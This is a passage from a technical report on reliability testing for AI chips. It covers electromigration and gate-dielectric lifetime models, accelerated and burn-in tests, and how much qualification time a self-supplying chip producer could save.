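where σ is the standard deviation of those logarithms. Engineers convert that time to the operating temperature and compare it with the target life. Black's equation then gives the allowed current:

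jmax = jtest × (t0.1% / target life)^(1/n)

This estimate starts from the median life of 270 hours at 250°C and uses an activation energy of 0.75 eV for the whole set, n of 1.2 and an assumed σ of 0.3. At 110°C and the same current, the median becomes 118,000 hours, and 0.1% of wires fail by about 47,000 hours. If no more than 0.1% may fail within 100,000 hours, the designer can use up to 53% of the test current. If the target is four years, or 35,000 hours, the limit rises to 127%, 2.4 times as much.

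An actor that needs its chips to last only four years could therefore, on paper, run much more current through their wires. But 2.4 times the current produces nearly six times the heat in the wire and also increases the voltage lost along it. Cooling gives a safer gain. With the same activation energy, a wire at 70°C lasts about 14 times as long as one at 110°C. The well-cooled H100 processors that Latif and colleagues measured ran below 70°C, except at hot spots.

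The limits derived from these tests are also cruder than the tests. According to Sapatnekar, design software typically flags any wire whose current exceeds the limit and exempts short ones. This method checks each stretch of wire separately, but stress builds up across connected stretches. When two stretches carry different currents in the same direction, the one nearer the electron source can break first even if its current is lower. On the other hand, a chip's power supply grid has many parallel paths and can survive a rise of more than 10% in the resistance of one of them. Signal wires carry current in alternating directions, which reverses much of the damage (70% or more, according to Blish and Durrant). Sapatnekar says that fast physics-based methods now exist but haven't moved from research into practice. An actor willing to adopt them early might recover some of the margin, but the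 models still need measurements from the fab's own wires.

### Faster tests for wires

The simplest way to save time is to test the wires while they are still on the wafer. Conventional tests require cutting up the wafer and packaging each test structure. FormFactor's *Wafer-Level Electromigration* says that skipping this step saves days or even weeks. The stress can stay the same, so the actor loses no information.

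Other methods shorten the stress. In the isothermal test, the current heats the wire, and a computer adjusts the current to hold the temperature steady, using the wire's resistance to measure its temperature. SWEAT, the Standard Wafer-Level Electromigration Accelerated Test, adjusts the current to keep the predicted time to failure constant. By Black's equation, the wires that lasted 19 hours at 350°C would fail in about 23 minutes at 450°C and five times the current, if n and Ea stayed the same.

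That condition is hard to meet. Blish and Durrant warn that heating the engineers haven't accounted for can make n appear much greater than 2. If the true value is 1.2 and the test gives 2, the predicted lifetime at a tenth of the test current is six times too long. Menon, Fazekas and colleagues, in *Impact of Test-Structure Design and Test Methods for Electromigration Testing*, compared four methods and six test structures on aluminium wires in 1999. The spread of failure times, σ, was largest with SWEAT and smallest with an isothermal version of it, and the structure's design did not affect it. The usual way of estimating a wire's temperature from its resistance could also give too low a value. The wire then failed sooner because it was hotter than the engineers thought, which made it look less reliable than it was.

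A change in σ matters because designers work from the earliest failures. With the same median life, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 cuts the time to 0.1% failures by almost half.

JEDEC's *Isothermal Electromigration Test Procedure* (2007), or JESD61, presents its method mainly as a way to monitor wiring during process development and production, and as a complement to the test on packaged parts. *Standard JEDEC JESD61A.01 Isothermal Electromigration Test Procedure* (Impronta, 2007) describes that revision, which extended the method from aluminium to copper, and a standards catalogue still lists the text as current. FormFactor says the industry now largely considers SWEAT and isothermal tests useful for catching defects and process drift, but not for predicting wear-out. FormFactor has a commercial reason to say so, because it sells equipment for the conventional test on wafers, but JEDEC's stated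 scope also supports this view.

A self-supplying actor with its own fab can use the fast tests to compare recipes within a day and to spot bad wafers. It still needs to run the three-week test at least once for each kind of wire to set the limits it gives its designers.

### How an insulator breaks down

Under voltage, electrons leak through the gate insulator, damage its atomic bonds and leave defects at random places. *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (2025), a review of design techniques for reliable circuits, describes three stages of failure. First, trapped charge changes the transistor's properties. Then enough defects line up to form a conducting path and the leakage rises, which is called a soft breakdown. Finally, the current heats the path until the insulator breaks down completely.

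A thinner layer needs fewer defects to bridge it, so chance has more influence and the times to breakdown vary more, which lowers the Weibull shape parameter β. A chip fails when its weakest spot does. If a product has R times as much gate area as a test structure, its characteristic life is

η(product) = η(test) × R^(−1/β)

Because of this scaling, a few small structures can represent a chip with billions of transistors, but the predicted life depends strongly on β. *A Review of Reliability in Gate-All-Around Nanosheet Devices* (Wang, 2024) cites values of 1.1 to 1.8 for the newest type of transistor. Suppose a product has a million times the gate area of a test structure, and its maker will accept breakdown in one chip in a thousand. With β at 1.8, the product's predicted life is 1/100,000 of the test structure's characteristic life. With β at 1.1, it is about 1/150 million, which is about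 1,500 times shorter.

JEDEC's *JESD92* and the more comprehensive *JESD263* define the standard test, in which engineers hold a constant voltage across the insulator until it breaks. They repeat this at several voltages and temperatures and on structures of different areas. How long the test takes depends on the voltage.

### Two models of voltage

To get from a test that lasts hours to a product that lasts years, engineers need a formula for how voltage shortens life, and the choice has been in dispute for decades. The field-based model, or E-model, has the lifetime fall exponentially with the electric field, which is the voltage divided by the insulator's thickness:

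t = A × exp(−γE) × exp(Ea / kT)

where γ is a constant that the engineers fit to their data. In Blish and Durrant's example, a test runs at 300°C and 8 million volts per centimetre, and the chip is used at 50°C and half that field. The field accounts for a factor of about 160,000 and the temperature for about 127,000. Together they make one hour of testing equivalent to some 20 billion hours of use.

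In the 1/E model, the E-model's main rival at the time, current through the insulator causes the damage and the exponent contains the inverse of the field. With the typical constant Blish and Durrant list for it, halving the field would lengthen life by a factor of about 10^19, compared with 160,000 under the E-model. They favoured the E-model because it fitted long tests at low fields better, but they limited both models to silicon dioxide thicker than about 4 nanometres and said the models' accuracy for thinner layers was unknown.

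For very thin insulators, engineers often use a power law instead:

t = A × V^(−N)

*Extending Silicon Lifetime* associates this model with electrons that break hydrogen bonds near the silicon surface. An electron can cross a very thin layer without losing much energy, so the damage it does depends more on the voltage than on the field.

The two formulas can fit the same test data and still predict different lifetimes in normal use. Suppose the tests centre on 1.2 volts, the product runs at 0.75 volts, and lifetime near 1.2 volts is inversely proportional to the 40th power of the voltage. The power law predicts that the insulator lasts about 146 million times longer in use than in the test. An exponential with the same slope at 1.2 volts predicts 3.3 million times, a lifetime 45 times shorter. Most of this difference arises at voltages where the insulator takes too long to fail for a laboratory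 to observe.

Engineers can narrow the uncertainty by testing at lower voltages, but with an exponent of 40, each 6% cut in voltage makes the test ten times as long. If breakdown takes 10 hours at 1.2 volts, it takes 100 hours at 1.13 and 1,000 hours at 1.07, which is still more than 40% above the normal voltage. An actor in a hurry would be most tempted to cut these low-voltage tests, and would then have little choice but to use the pessimistic exponential model.

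### Faster tests for insulators

JEDEC's *Procedure for the Wafer-Level Testing of Thin Dielectrics* (JESD35, 2001) describes fast tests that raise the voltage or current until the insulator breaks, or raise the current and then hold it constant. JESD263 also includes ramp tests and a method for comparing their results with those of the constant-voltage test.

Each moment of a voltage ramp uses up a share of the insulator's life, and if the power law holds, nearly all the damage occurs near the end. A steady ramp from zero that lasts T seconds then does the same damage as T/(N + 1) seconds at the final voltage, where N is the power law's exponent. When N is 40, a 20-second ramp is equivalent to about half a second at the final voltage. Engineers can also find N by running ramps at different speeds. If N is 40, a ramp ten times slower should break the insulator at a voltage about 5.5% lower.

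The weakness is that small measurement errors cause large errors in the predicted life. If the engineers had measured a drop of 5% instead of 5.5%, they would have calculated an exponent of 44. That difference changes the predicted life about 50-fold when they extrapolate from breakdown at 2 volts to use at 0.75 volts.

Experiments on older insulators nevertheless found good agreement between fast and long tests. Chen, Suehle and colleagues (1998), in *A New Technique for Determining Long-Term TDDB Acceleration Parameters*, combined two curves of voltage against time from fast current-injection tests. Their acceleration parameters were statistically identical to those from long constant-voltage tests, and the fast method took less than a tenth of the time and needed fewer samples. *The sensitivity and correlation study on Jramp test* (1999), from Bell Labs, used the same two-curve approach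 to compare the insulators of different processes. It also found that, for monitoring production, the current ramp was less sensitive than a short constant-voltage test at high field.

These experiments tested silicon dioxide, whereas modern gates combine a thin oxide with a different insulator. As JESD263 suggests, an actor could still run both the slow tests and the fast ramps once on its own process and, if the results agree, rely on ramps for later changes. The evidence for replacing slow tests with fast ones is stronger for insulators than for wires, where fast tests mainly find defects.

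### Transistor ageing

Ageing shifts the voltage at which a transistor switches but rarely makes it fail outright. In bias temperature instability, a voltage on the gate creates and fills defects at the edge of the insulator. In hot-carrier injection, fast-moving charges in the channel do similar damage while the transistor switches.

Engineers stress single transistors at raised voltage and track the drift, which tends to follow a power of time:

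drift = A × t^n

Here n is a time exponent, unrelated to the one in Black's equation. For hot carriers in the newest transistors, Wang cites median values of 0.25 to 0.4. With those values, a chip drifts 70 to 80% as far in four years as in ten, because most of the change comes early. An actor planning for a short chip life can therefore remove only a little of the speed margin that designers leave for ageing.

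These are the quickest wear-out tests. Many of the experiments in Wang's review lasted 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes) for each condition. Extrapolating from 1,000 seconds to four years multiplies the drift by 19 if the time exponent is 0.25 and by 109 if it is 0.4, so engineers have to run some samples for longer to determine the exponent. Because some of the damage heals once the stress ends, equipment has to measure it within milliseconds. Blish and Durrant treat the lifetime from a steady hot-carrier test as a way to compare processes, since a transistor in a working circuit is under that stress only part of the time.

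Raising the supply voltage makes up for lost speed but shortens the insulator's life. Setting it too high damages chips, as happened with some Intel desktop processors, which became unstable.

### Gate-all-around transistors and new metals

At about 3 nanometres and below, the industry is moving to gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds several stacked thin sheets of silicon. Wang finds that they age and break down by the same physical processes as the fin-shaped transistors they replace. In one 3-nanometre process she reviews, the gate insulator was about as durable as in 4- and 8-nanometre fin processes, and one form of bias temperature instability was about 20% milder. *Channel material and inner spacer impact on gate stack TDDB*, from IBM, also reports robust resistance to breakdown, with a narrower margin for p-type transistors, one of the two types in every logic circuit.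 *Wafer-Level 1/f Noise Characterization of Scaled P-Type Nanosheets* (2026) used electrical noise, an indicator of defects, to compare p-type gate-all-around transistors with flat ones made with the same gate materials, and found similar defect densities.

The new structure has weak points of its own:

- The inner spacer, a small insulator between the gate and the transistor's current terminals, has a lower β than the gate insulator and gains less life from a cut in voltage. Wang expects it to fail first near normal voltage. One projection allows it 1.3 volts at 125°C for 100 failures per million, which is still comfortably above the voltage of AI logic.
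- Thinner sheets age faster because the electric field concentrates at their corners. Hot-carrier damage in n-type transistors was about 1.7 times as great with 4-nanometre sheets as with 6-nanometre ones.
- Insulating layers surround the sheets and trap heat, so the transistors run hotter than the chip around them.

Zhou (2025), in *An Overview of Hot Carrier Degradation on Gate-All-Around Nanosheet Transistors*, also lists geometry, corners and self-heating among the main influences on hot-carrier damage. A fab's results therefore depend on dimensions it controls to within a nanometre or two, which makes it hard to use another fab's. Few such results are available anyway. Zakariae Chbili of Intel, introducing a session in the *Year-in-Review* of IRPS, the industry's main reliability conference, noted that the first reliability papers on 2-nanometre processes appeared only in 2024.

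Copper is also reaching its limits, because in very narrow wires its resistance rises sharply and the lining takes up a growing share of the space. *A Transport Framework for Evaluating Nanoscale Interconnect Materials* (2026) identifies ruthenium and molybdenum as promising replacements that may need no lining. Their atoms bind to each other more strongly than copper's, which should slow electromigration. *First-principles high-throughput screening of ruthenium compounds for advanced interconnects* (2026) ranks candidate materials using that binding strength as a stand-in for reliability. Sankaran, Moors and colleagues at the Belgian research centre imec calculated that several aluminium compounds could beat copper on both conductivity and reliability (*Exploring binary intermetallics for advanced interconnect applications using ab initio simulations*, 2025).

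These predictions are based on material properties and can't replace a test. Copper's lifetime, for example, changed a hundredfold depending on the layer on top of it, an effect that can't be predicted from the strength of the metal's bonds. An actor that adopted a new metal and skipped the tests would have no operating history to rely on.

### What a guess would cost

A customer of an established foundry receives current limits, voltage limits and ageing models with the design rules. An outsider has much less information. Vora (2025), in *Comparison of Effects of Process Technology-Derived Input Parameters of Die-Level Failure Models*, tried to assess finished chips from public sources. Datasheets left out the gate voltages, currents and internal dimensions that the failure models need, so he estimated them from papers on similar processes. He also had to calculate the constant A in Black's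 equation from published lifetimes.

An actor with its own fab could do something similar and add safety margins. It might run only the one-day wire test at 350°C and take the activation energy from the literature. If it cautiously assumed 0.65 eV and the true value was 0.75 eV, it would underestimate the median life at 110°C by a factor of 3.2, so it would make its most heavily loaded wires 2.6 times as wide as necessary. Those are mainly the power wires, and the extra metal would take space from the signal wires.

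Guessing the voltage limit takes up less room but slows the chip more. If an insulator's lifetime is inversely proportional to the 40th power of voltage, lowering the voltage by about 6% makes it last ten times as long. An actor unsure of its insulator's life by a factor of 1,000 would have to run its chips 16% below the voltage it would otherwise choose. If clock speed falls in proportion, each chip does 16% less work and draws about 40% less power. An actor short of electricity might not mind that much, although memory cells stop working reliably if the voltage drops too far.

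Trading chip life for speed is just as bad an exchange. An actor that accepted a tenth of the life could raise the voltage by only 6%. If it raised the clock in proportion, the chips would be 6% faster but use about 19% more power, so the cluster would do 11% less computing per watt.

The exponent of 40 is an assumption, and each fab has to measure its own. The voltage factor in IEC's car-chip example corresponds to an exponent of about 14.5, but that chip probably has a much thicker insulator. The table shows how the exchange varies.

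| Exponent N | Extra voltage for a tenth of the life | Extra voltage for 35,000 hours instead of 100,000 | Life left if the voltage is 5% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.5 | 17% | 7.5% | 49% |
| 30 | 8% | 3.6% | 23% |
| 40 | 6% | 2.7% | 14% |
| 50 | 5% | 2.1% | 9% |

With a voltage exponent of 30 to 50, designing for four years instead of the usual 100,000 hours allows only 2 to 4% more voltage, while setting the voltage 5% too high shortens the insulator's life by at least three-quarters. The breakdown tests are therefore more useful for finding the voltage limit than for showing how far a short-lived chip may exceed it.

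The two kinds of limit also differ in when the actor has to know them. Changing wire widths after the fab has made the masks that print the design requires new masks and new wafers, but the operator can change the supply voltage and clock speed at any time. An actor could design wide power wires, run its first chips at a low voltage while the slow breakdown tests continue, and raise the voltage when the results arrive. Running slower at first would also protect the wires. Cutting voltage and clock speed by 10% each reduces the switching current by about 19%, which by Black's equation extends copper's life by nearly 30%, not counting the benefit of a cooler chip.

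## Laboratory tests of whole chips and packages

Limits on current and voltage protect a chip only if the fab built its wires and insulators as intended. The final test can miss stray particles, weak spots in the insulation, and voids inside vias. Later, packaging can crack the chip, and the heat of soldering can force the package's layers apart (delamination), after which moisture can corrode the metal. Static electricity from careless handling can also destroy an input. A few dozen test wires are unlikely to contain any of these faults, so engineers also stress finished parts.

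### Early failures and burn-in

The early-life test lasts up to a week, and its sample size depends on how many failures the maker will tolerate. By JEDEC's table, if 229 chips all survive, the maker can be 60% confident that no more than 4,000 in a million will fail early. Lowering that limit to 500 per million takes 1,833 chips, and lowering it to 100 takes 9,163. If one of the 1,833 fails, the required sample rises to 4,045. In a 100,000-chip cluster, 4,000 per million means 400 dead chips, so an owner with 400 spares could settle for the smallest of these samples.

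According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Easing the Stress for Package-Level Burn-In*, most AI assemblies go through burn-in, but consumer chips rarely do. Burn-in of the finished package typically lasts 24 to 48 hours.

Raising the voltage speeds up aging more efficiently than raising the temperature. The same article uses the power law for voltage, with an exponent of 20 to 40 for most defects, so one hour at 1.33 times the normal voltage represents between 300 and 90,000 hours of use. Extra voltage works well for exposing thin spots in the insulation between two conductors. Voids in vias and wires respond mainly to heat. Engineers can expose them faster by baking the bare wafer at 200 to 300°C than by baking packaged chips, because packages tolerate only 150 to 175°C.

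Burn-in also ages the good chips, but an actor that plans to retire its chips early can accept more of this aging than a seller can. If the insulators have a design life of 100,000 hours and the actor retires its chips after 35,000, burn-in can use up part of the remaining 65,000. If sound insulators have a voltage exponent of 40, each hour at 25% above normal voltage uses up about 7,500 hours of life, so the actor could run burn-in for eight hours. With an exponent of 20, eight hours would use up only about 700 hours of life but would also expose far fewer defects. The actor therefore needs the results of its slow breakdown tests before it can choose a burn-in voltage safely.

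Burn-in can also damage chips through overheating, static discharge or a poor contact in the test socket. Chen He of the chip maker NXP told Semiconductor Engineering that his company had replaced most burn-in of packages with high-voltage stress and baking on the wafer. Software then picks out suspicious chips, such as those from the wafer's edge, for burn-in after packaging. He said that field data from hundreds of millions of devices showed better quality at lower cost. NXP needed several years to collect the data that convinced its car-industry customers. A self-supplying actor has no customers to convince, but to know which chips to suspect it would still need production data, which a new process lacks.

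Claude Castiglione of the packaging company Amkor described a simpler approach in the same article. Customers burn in every part at first, and if very few fail over about three months, they may burn in only 10 or 20% of them.

### Temperature cycling

A package combines silicon, copper, solder and plastic, which expand by different amounts when they warm up. Repeated heating and cooling flexes the joints between them until something cracks. JEDEC's test requires fewer cycles for wider temperature ranges, from 500 cycles between −65 and 150°C to 2,300 between 0 and 100°C. Assuming two cycles an hour, 2,300 cycles take 48 days, slightly longer than the 1,000-hour HTOL test.

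Engineers convert test cycles into use with the Coffin–Manson relationship:

AF = (ΔTtest / ΔTuse)^m

ΔT is the size of the temperature swing, and m depends on what breaks. *SSB-1*, Livingston's paper on using plastic-packaged chips in military equipment, gives m as 1 to 3 for soft metals such as solder, 3 to 5 for common chip alloys and the compounds that form at joints, and 6 to 8 for brittle fracture. The table uses a middle value for each and, as before, ten swings a day for four years, or 14,600 in all. Latif and colleagues' liquid-cooled processors would swing by about 25°C between idling at water temperature and running at full load.

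| What breaks | m | Test cycles (0 to 100°C) equal to 14,600 swings of 40°C | Test cycles equal to 14,600 swings of 25°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solder and other soft metals | 2 | 2,336 | 913 |
| Chip alloys and joint compounds | 4 | 374 | 57 |
| Silicon and other brittle layers | 7 | 24 | 1 |

The standard 2,300 cycles roughly match the harsher use for solder but are far too severe for brittle layers. Colder and wider cycles worsen this mismatch, because a larger temperature swing exaggerates brittle cracking more than solder fatigue. JEDEC cautions that test ranges extending below 0°C may not suit chips that never get that cold, or chips mounted face down on an organic substrate, as large AI processors usually are.

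The effect of small temperature swings is harder to judge. If pauses in a training job changed the chip's temperature by 5°C once a minute for four years, the formula with m = 2 would equate them to about 5,300 test cycles, more than twice the standard number. This is probably an overestimate, because the formula describes fatigue from large swings, and metal may recover fully from a small one. The actor can at least measure how large and frequent the swings are by recording its processors' temperatures during a real training run.

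### How the humidity test shrank to four days

The original humidity test takes 1,000 hours at 85°C and 85% relative humidity. By the time Livingston wrote, plastic packages had become so resistant that they could take thousands of hours to produce a useful result. JEDEC's *Highly-Accelerated Temperature and Humidity Stress Test (HAST)* describes a faster version, run in a pressure chamber for 96 hours at 130°C and the same humidity. JEDEC treats this as equivalent to at least 1,000 hours of the original test for parts that finish absorbing moisture within 24 hours.

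A formula by Hallberg and Peck, which Livingston recommends, gives a check on that figure:

AF = (RHtest / RHuse)³ × exp[(Ea / k) × (1/Tuse − 1/Ttest)]

RH is the relative humidity and Ea is the activation energy, usually 0.90 eV. If we take the older test as the "use" condition, the humidity term is 1 because both tests run at 85% relative humidity. The temperature term is about 26, so 96 hours of the newer test correspond to roughly 2,500 hours of the older one. JEDEC's claim of 1,000 hours would hold even if Ea were as low as 0.65 eV.

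The formula alone would not have justified the change. Manufacturers that adopted the fast test compared lots they knew to be sensitive to moisture and checked that the parts failed in the same way. The method also has limits:

- Parts that absorb moisture slowly need a longer test.
- Moisture softens the plastic at a lower temperature than usual, and a softened package can fail in ways that the older test would never produce.
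- Livingston cites a recommended ceiling of 130°C for plastic packages.
- For packages that connect through a grid of solder balls, JEDEC suggests 110°C for 264 hours, which by the same formula is still equivalent to nearly 1,800 hours of the older test.

To shorten a different test, an actor could follow the same procedure. It would need a batch of parts with a known weakness and would have to cut open the failures from both versions of the test to compare them. The fast humidity test saves 38 days, but only if no other 1,000-hour test is running at the same time.

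Moisture can also damage a chip before it is switched on. It seeps into the plastic package during storage, then expands when the package is soldered to a board at over 200°C, which can crack the plastic. Engineers therefore soak samples in damp air and heat them as if for soldering before the cycling and humidity tests. Winbond's *Quality and Reliability Report* lists 1,155 memory chips put through this preparation in each of four quarters to early 2025, with no failures. That puts the failure rate below 0.05% with 90% confidence, though these are small packages from an established maker. Handling rules reduce the risk further by limiting how long packages can spend in factory air. The limit for a common grade is one week, according to a chart in the trade magazine *Electronic Device Failure Analysis*. An actor that controls its own assembly line can keep its chips dry until soldering.

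### Static electricity, latch-up and radiation

JEDEC requires tests for static discharge and latch-up on each new device, even when test results from an already qualified family cover nearly every other requirement. For static discharge, engineers apply one pulse that imitates a charged person touching a pin and another that imitates a charged chip touching metal. The results give the chip a sensitivity class, which the factory uses to decide how carefully to handle it. For latch-up, engineers try to trigger a lasting short circuit inside the chip.

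Chips with a lot of memory also need a test for errors caused by radiation. Engineers can either put three chips in a particle beam or run working systems until they have collected ten errors or a million device-hours. A 100,000-chip cluster accumulates a million device-hours in ten hours, so its owner can complete this test with almost no extra work if it logs memory errors from the start.

### Fifteen parts instead of 77

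Joseph Bernstein and his group at Ariel University propose replacing the HTOL test with multiple-temperature operating life (MTOL), which stresses chips under several very different conditions. Bernstein claims that testing 15 parts for 200 hours can predict a failure rate as reliably as the usual test of 77 parts for 1,000 hours, using about 4% of the device-hours.

He argues that different failure mechanisms respond differently to heat and voltage, so a single test at 125°C mostly measures whichever mechanism dominates at that temperature. Bernstein, Bensoussan and Bender (2016), in *Reliability prediction with MTOL*, tested 45- and 28-nanometre programmable chips that TSMC made for Xilinx. They programmed each chip with hundreds of ring oscillators, which are loops of an odd number of inverters around which a signal circulates endlessly. As the transistors age, the signal takes longer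 to go round and the frequency drops. A computer recorded the frequencies every five minutes while each board ran in an oven for 200 to 500 hours. The researchers extrapolated the slowdown and counted a 10% loss of frequency as a failure.

They ran the 45-nanometre chips from about −60 to 154°C and at 1.2 to 3 volts, against a normal 1.2. In the cold at high voltage, hot carriers caused almost all the ageing. Bias temperature instability dominated in hot chips, and electromigration contributed up to a third at normal voltage and high frequency. The total failure rate is the sum of the three:

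FIT(total) = FIT(hot carriers) + FIT(bias temperature instability) + FIT(electromigration)

Because each term depends differently on temperature, voltage and frequency, tests under three sufficiently different conditions give three equations, which the group solved for each mechanism's contribution. For a 45-nanometre chip at normal voltage, the model predicts 28 FIT at 50°C and 351 FIT at 100°C. At 125°C, close to HTOL conditions, bias temperature instability accounts for 87% of the predicted failure rate and hot carriers for virtually none.

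The method measures ageing well, but it is a much weaker replacement for qualification. If 15 chips all survive, we can say with 90% confidence only that fewer than 14% of chips would fail, compared with 1% for the standard 231. Hundreds of oscillators on one chip don't help find a defect that occurs in one chip in a thousand. The three mechanisms don't include dielectric breakdown, which can make a chip fail without slowing it first. Because the voltages are more than twice the normal level, the predictions also depend on a long extrapolation.

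Bernstein's group also acknowledges that adding failure rates works only if each rate is roughly constant over time. The method breaks down for wear-out with a Weibull β of 2 or more. That limitation may matter more for newer chips. Bender and Bernstein (2021) reported in *Microchip Health Monitoring System Using the FLL Circuit* that recent devices have one dominant mechanism and steep Weibull slopes. Bender, Bernstein and Bensoussan found in *Reliability prediction of FinFET FPGAs by MTOL* that bias temperature instability affected the lifetime of 16-nanometre chips more than all the other mechanisms. Having one dominant mechanism reduces the need for the equations, and steep slopes make the end of life easier to predict from early drift.

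Raising the stress to save time can destroy the sample through a different mechanism than the one being measured. *Adaptive Sequential Test Planning for Multi-Mechanism Reliability Qualification* (2026) simulates a planner that searches for the best stress conditions for measuring bias temperature instability. The planner keeps separate running totals of the damage from electromigration and dielectric breakdown, counting each period of stress as a fraction of the time to failure under those conditions, and treats the sample as dead when either total exceeds one. Because this is a simulation, the planner has more accurate damage models than an engineer with a new process would.

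An actor that designs its own chips could build ring oscillators into them and track ageing in the laboratory and later in the cluster. That would make MTOL useful for estimating the slowdown after about eight days. The actor would still need a large sample to find defects.

### When one bad part ruins the package

A large AI processor combines several compute dies (bare chips) and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a shared layer of silicon, which sits on an organic substrate. After assembly, a bad part usually can't be replaced. *Burn-In at an Inflection Point* (Israni, 2026), a keynote at a chip-testing conference, put the loss at $20,000 to $40,000 per module. In its illustrative example, the compute die has an 80% chance of being good, each of the eight memory stacks 95%, and the optical parts 60%, so only 32% of packages would work. Without the optical parts, 53% would.

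The risk of early failure compounds across a package's parts in the same way. If a package has two compute dies and eight memory stacks, each with a 0.5% chance of failing in its first months, 4.9% of packages would fail in that time. A cluster of 100,000 packages would lose about 4,900 of them, worth $98 million to $196 million by Israni's figures. If screening cut each part's risk to 0.05%, the cluster would lose about 500.

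Chip makers are responding by testing more often. Hurtarte (2025) lists five testing stages for AI accelerators: the wafer, the separated die, the assembled module, the finished package and the complete system. Teradyne (2026), which sells test equipment, calls testing of dies, memory stacks and modules before final assembly "not optional". The industry association SEMI forecasts that test equipment sales will rise 31% in 2026, to $15.3 billion. Vernon Rogers of Aehr Test Systems told Semiconductor Engineering that finding a fault after packaging can cost 10 to 100 times as much as finding it on the wafer. His company sells wafer burn-in systems, so he has an interest in a high figure, but the multiplication above also suggests that finding faults late is expensive.

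Power limits how many dies on a wafer can be burned in at once. In Israni's example, a wafer has 80 dies that each draw 350 watts, or 28 kilowatts in total, but current equipment can handle about 3.5 kilowatts. Testing ten dies at a time turns a two-hour burn-in into 16 hours. He suggests running 40 dies at a time with only a quarter of their circuits active, which takes two passes. But if every circuit has to switch for the full two hours, the total is 16 hours again. At that rate, 100,000 packages with two such dies each need 2,500 wafers and 40,000 hours of burn-in, or about 56 wafer positions running for a month. The actor can avoid a delay by buying enough equipment.

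Finished packages are harder to stress realistically. Israni says the temperatures of parts in a package drawing 1 to 2 kilowatts can differ by more than 50°C, so an oven set to a single temperature stresses some parts too much and others too little. He also warns that HTOL may have to run longer because engineers can't apply as much stress to these chips. If cooling problems limited the silicon to 105°C instead of 125°C, the acceleration factor for use at 55°C would fall from 77 to 26, and matching the standard test would take about 2,900 hours, or four months.

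The connections between dies are another weak point. *Defect Analysis and Built-In-Self-Test for Chiplet Interconnects* (Bhoumik, Bailey and Chakrabarty, 2025) describes how warping, shifted dies and unequal expansion can misalign them in one type of package. Its simulations suggest that test circuits built into the chip can detect such faults. Nir Sever of proteanTecs, which makes on-chip monitors, told Semiconductor Engineering that these connections can only be tested after assembly, but that monitors can find a marginal one and a spare can sometimes replace it. Such repairs also work in the field, so an actor that designs in spare connections can tolerate some of these defects.

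### Which tests matter in one liquid-cooled building

Humidity tests lose most of their value. By the Hallberg–Peck formula, the 96-hour test is equivalent to about 500 years for an unpowered chip in a hall at 25°C and 50% humidity. A running chip is safer still because its heat drives moisture away. The saving depends on the air staying dry, though. In one of Livingston's examples, the estimated rate of moisture failures is 5 FIT at 70°C and 17.6% humidity but 2,431 FIT at 85°C and 90%. The standard tests don't cover leaks or condensation, because engineers take care to keep water from condensing in the test chamber. In a hall, water would condense on pipes carrying coolant at 20°C if the room reached 27°C and 70% humidity. According to SemiAnalysis, TSMC and Microsoft have presented designs that push coolant directly into the silicon, and an actor that adopted one would need new tests for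 leaks and corrosion.

Chips that will run only in a heated building don't need temperature cycling below freezing, unless they might get that cold on the way there. The 1,000-hour hot storage test can also be shortened. If the package stays at 75°C or below and the activation energy is 0.7 eV, about 560 hours at 150°C are equivalent to four years of use, so the test can end 18 days sooner.

Switching the power on and off becomes more important than cycling in an oven, because it reproduces the uneven heating inside a large package. An actor can do this on complete servers with their real cooling plates. At four minutes per cycle, 14,600 cycles take about 41 days and represent four years of ten swings a day without an acceleration formula. Solder deforms slowly, though, so a four-minute cycle may do less damage than one that lasts hours. Engineers also have to find out what caused any change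 they measure. *Cross Comparison Between Thermal Cycling and High Temperature Stress* points out that a cracked solder joint and an aged transistor can both show up as a change in voltage or resistance at a chip's connections.

Burn-in also becomes more important, and the actor can do most of it in the building. Israni considers burn-in of the complete system the best option for packages of 600 to 2,000 watts, ahead of package burn-in. A self-supplying actor can install its servers, turn down the cooling, raise the voltage within safe limits and run the burn-in while technicians are still setting up the rest of the cluster. Fleet operators already screen machines in service. By then, however, a failed memory stack ruins the whole package, so the actor still has to screen the dies and memory stacks before assembly.

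## What production schedules show about the time saved

Skipping a test brings the first useful chips forward only if other work was waiting for the result. Project managers call the longest chain of dependent steps the critical path. A delay on that path moves the finish date, but a step off the path can often take weeks longer without moving it. An actor therefore can't work out its saving by adding up the hours in its test plan.

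Meta's *The Need for Speed* (2025) gives an idea of how much time a company can save by planning around the dependencies between tasks. Meta's training servers with Nvidia's A100 processor went into production some 20 months after the A100 went on general sale. For the next generation, Meta's engineers entered every work item and its dependencies into a planning tool, banned padded time estimates, and ran tasks in parallel wherever they could. They needed four months for servers with the H100 and one month for a later system that used Meta's own chip. These times cover the servers, networks and software around a chip, but not the qualification of the chip itself. Meta ran real workloads on the H100 machines early in the project, which gave engineers many more hours of running time to find faults before production, so the time saved did not come from less testing.

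### From tape-out to working chips

IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from a policy think tank, divides the work into design, fabrication and packaging, after which technicians mount the chips in servers. Design ends with tape-out, when the designers hand the finished layout to the foundry. Several slow steps follow:

- The foundry makes the masks, the plates that carry the pattern of each layer. *ZettaLith* (2025), a proposal for a very large processor for running AI models, gives two to three months for this on the newest processes.
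- The fab processes the wafers. Zihao Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, cites figures that the US Semiconductor Industry Association gave in 2021: about 12 weeks on average, and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. Wang warns that they don't measure how fabs perform in 2026.
- A packaging plant joins the processor to its memory. Four weeks is an assumption.
- Engineers bring up the chip, which means powering up the first samples, hunting for design errors and getting software to run. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, report that OpenAI had spent about three months on this for its first processor by August 2026.

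On these figures, the 42-day HTOL test can't begin until the first packaged samples are ready, six to eight and a half months after tape-out. Bring-up, which shows whether the design works, and HTOL, which gives evidence about whether it will keep working, both need finished chips but can use different ones.

Maximilian Negele, in *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline*, estimated how long each step takes between tape-out and mass production on existing processes and listed ways to speed them up. He concluded that chip designers could probably go faster if they spent more than now makes commercial sense. He cares about speed because new chips supply computing power that helps produce the next ones. Extra money mostly lets a chip maker overlap steps, by paying for wafers it may have to throw away and for enough laboratory equipment to run every test at once. An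 actor that values saving a month more than a chip seller does would buy more of both.

### OpenAI's schedule and Nvidia's

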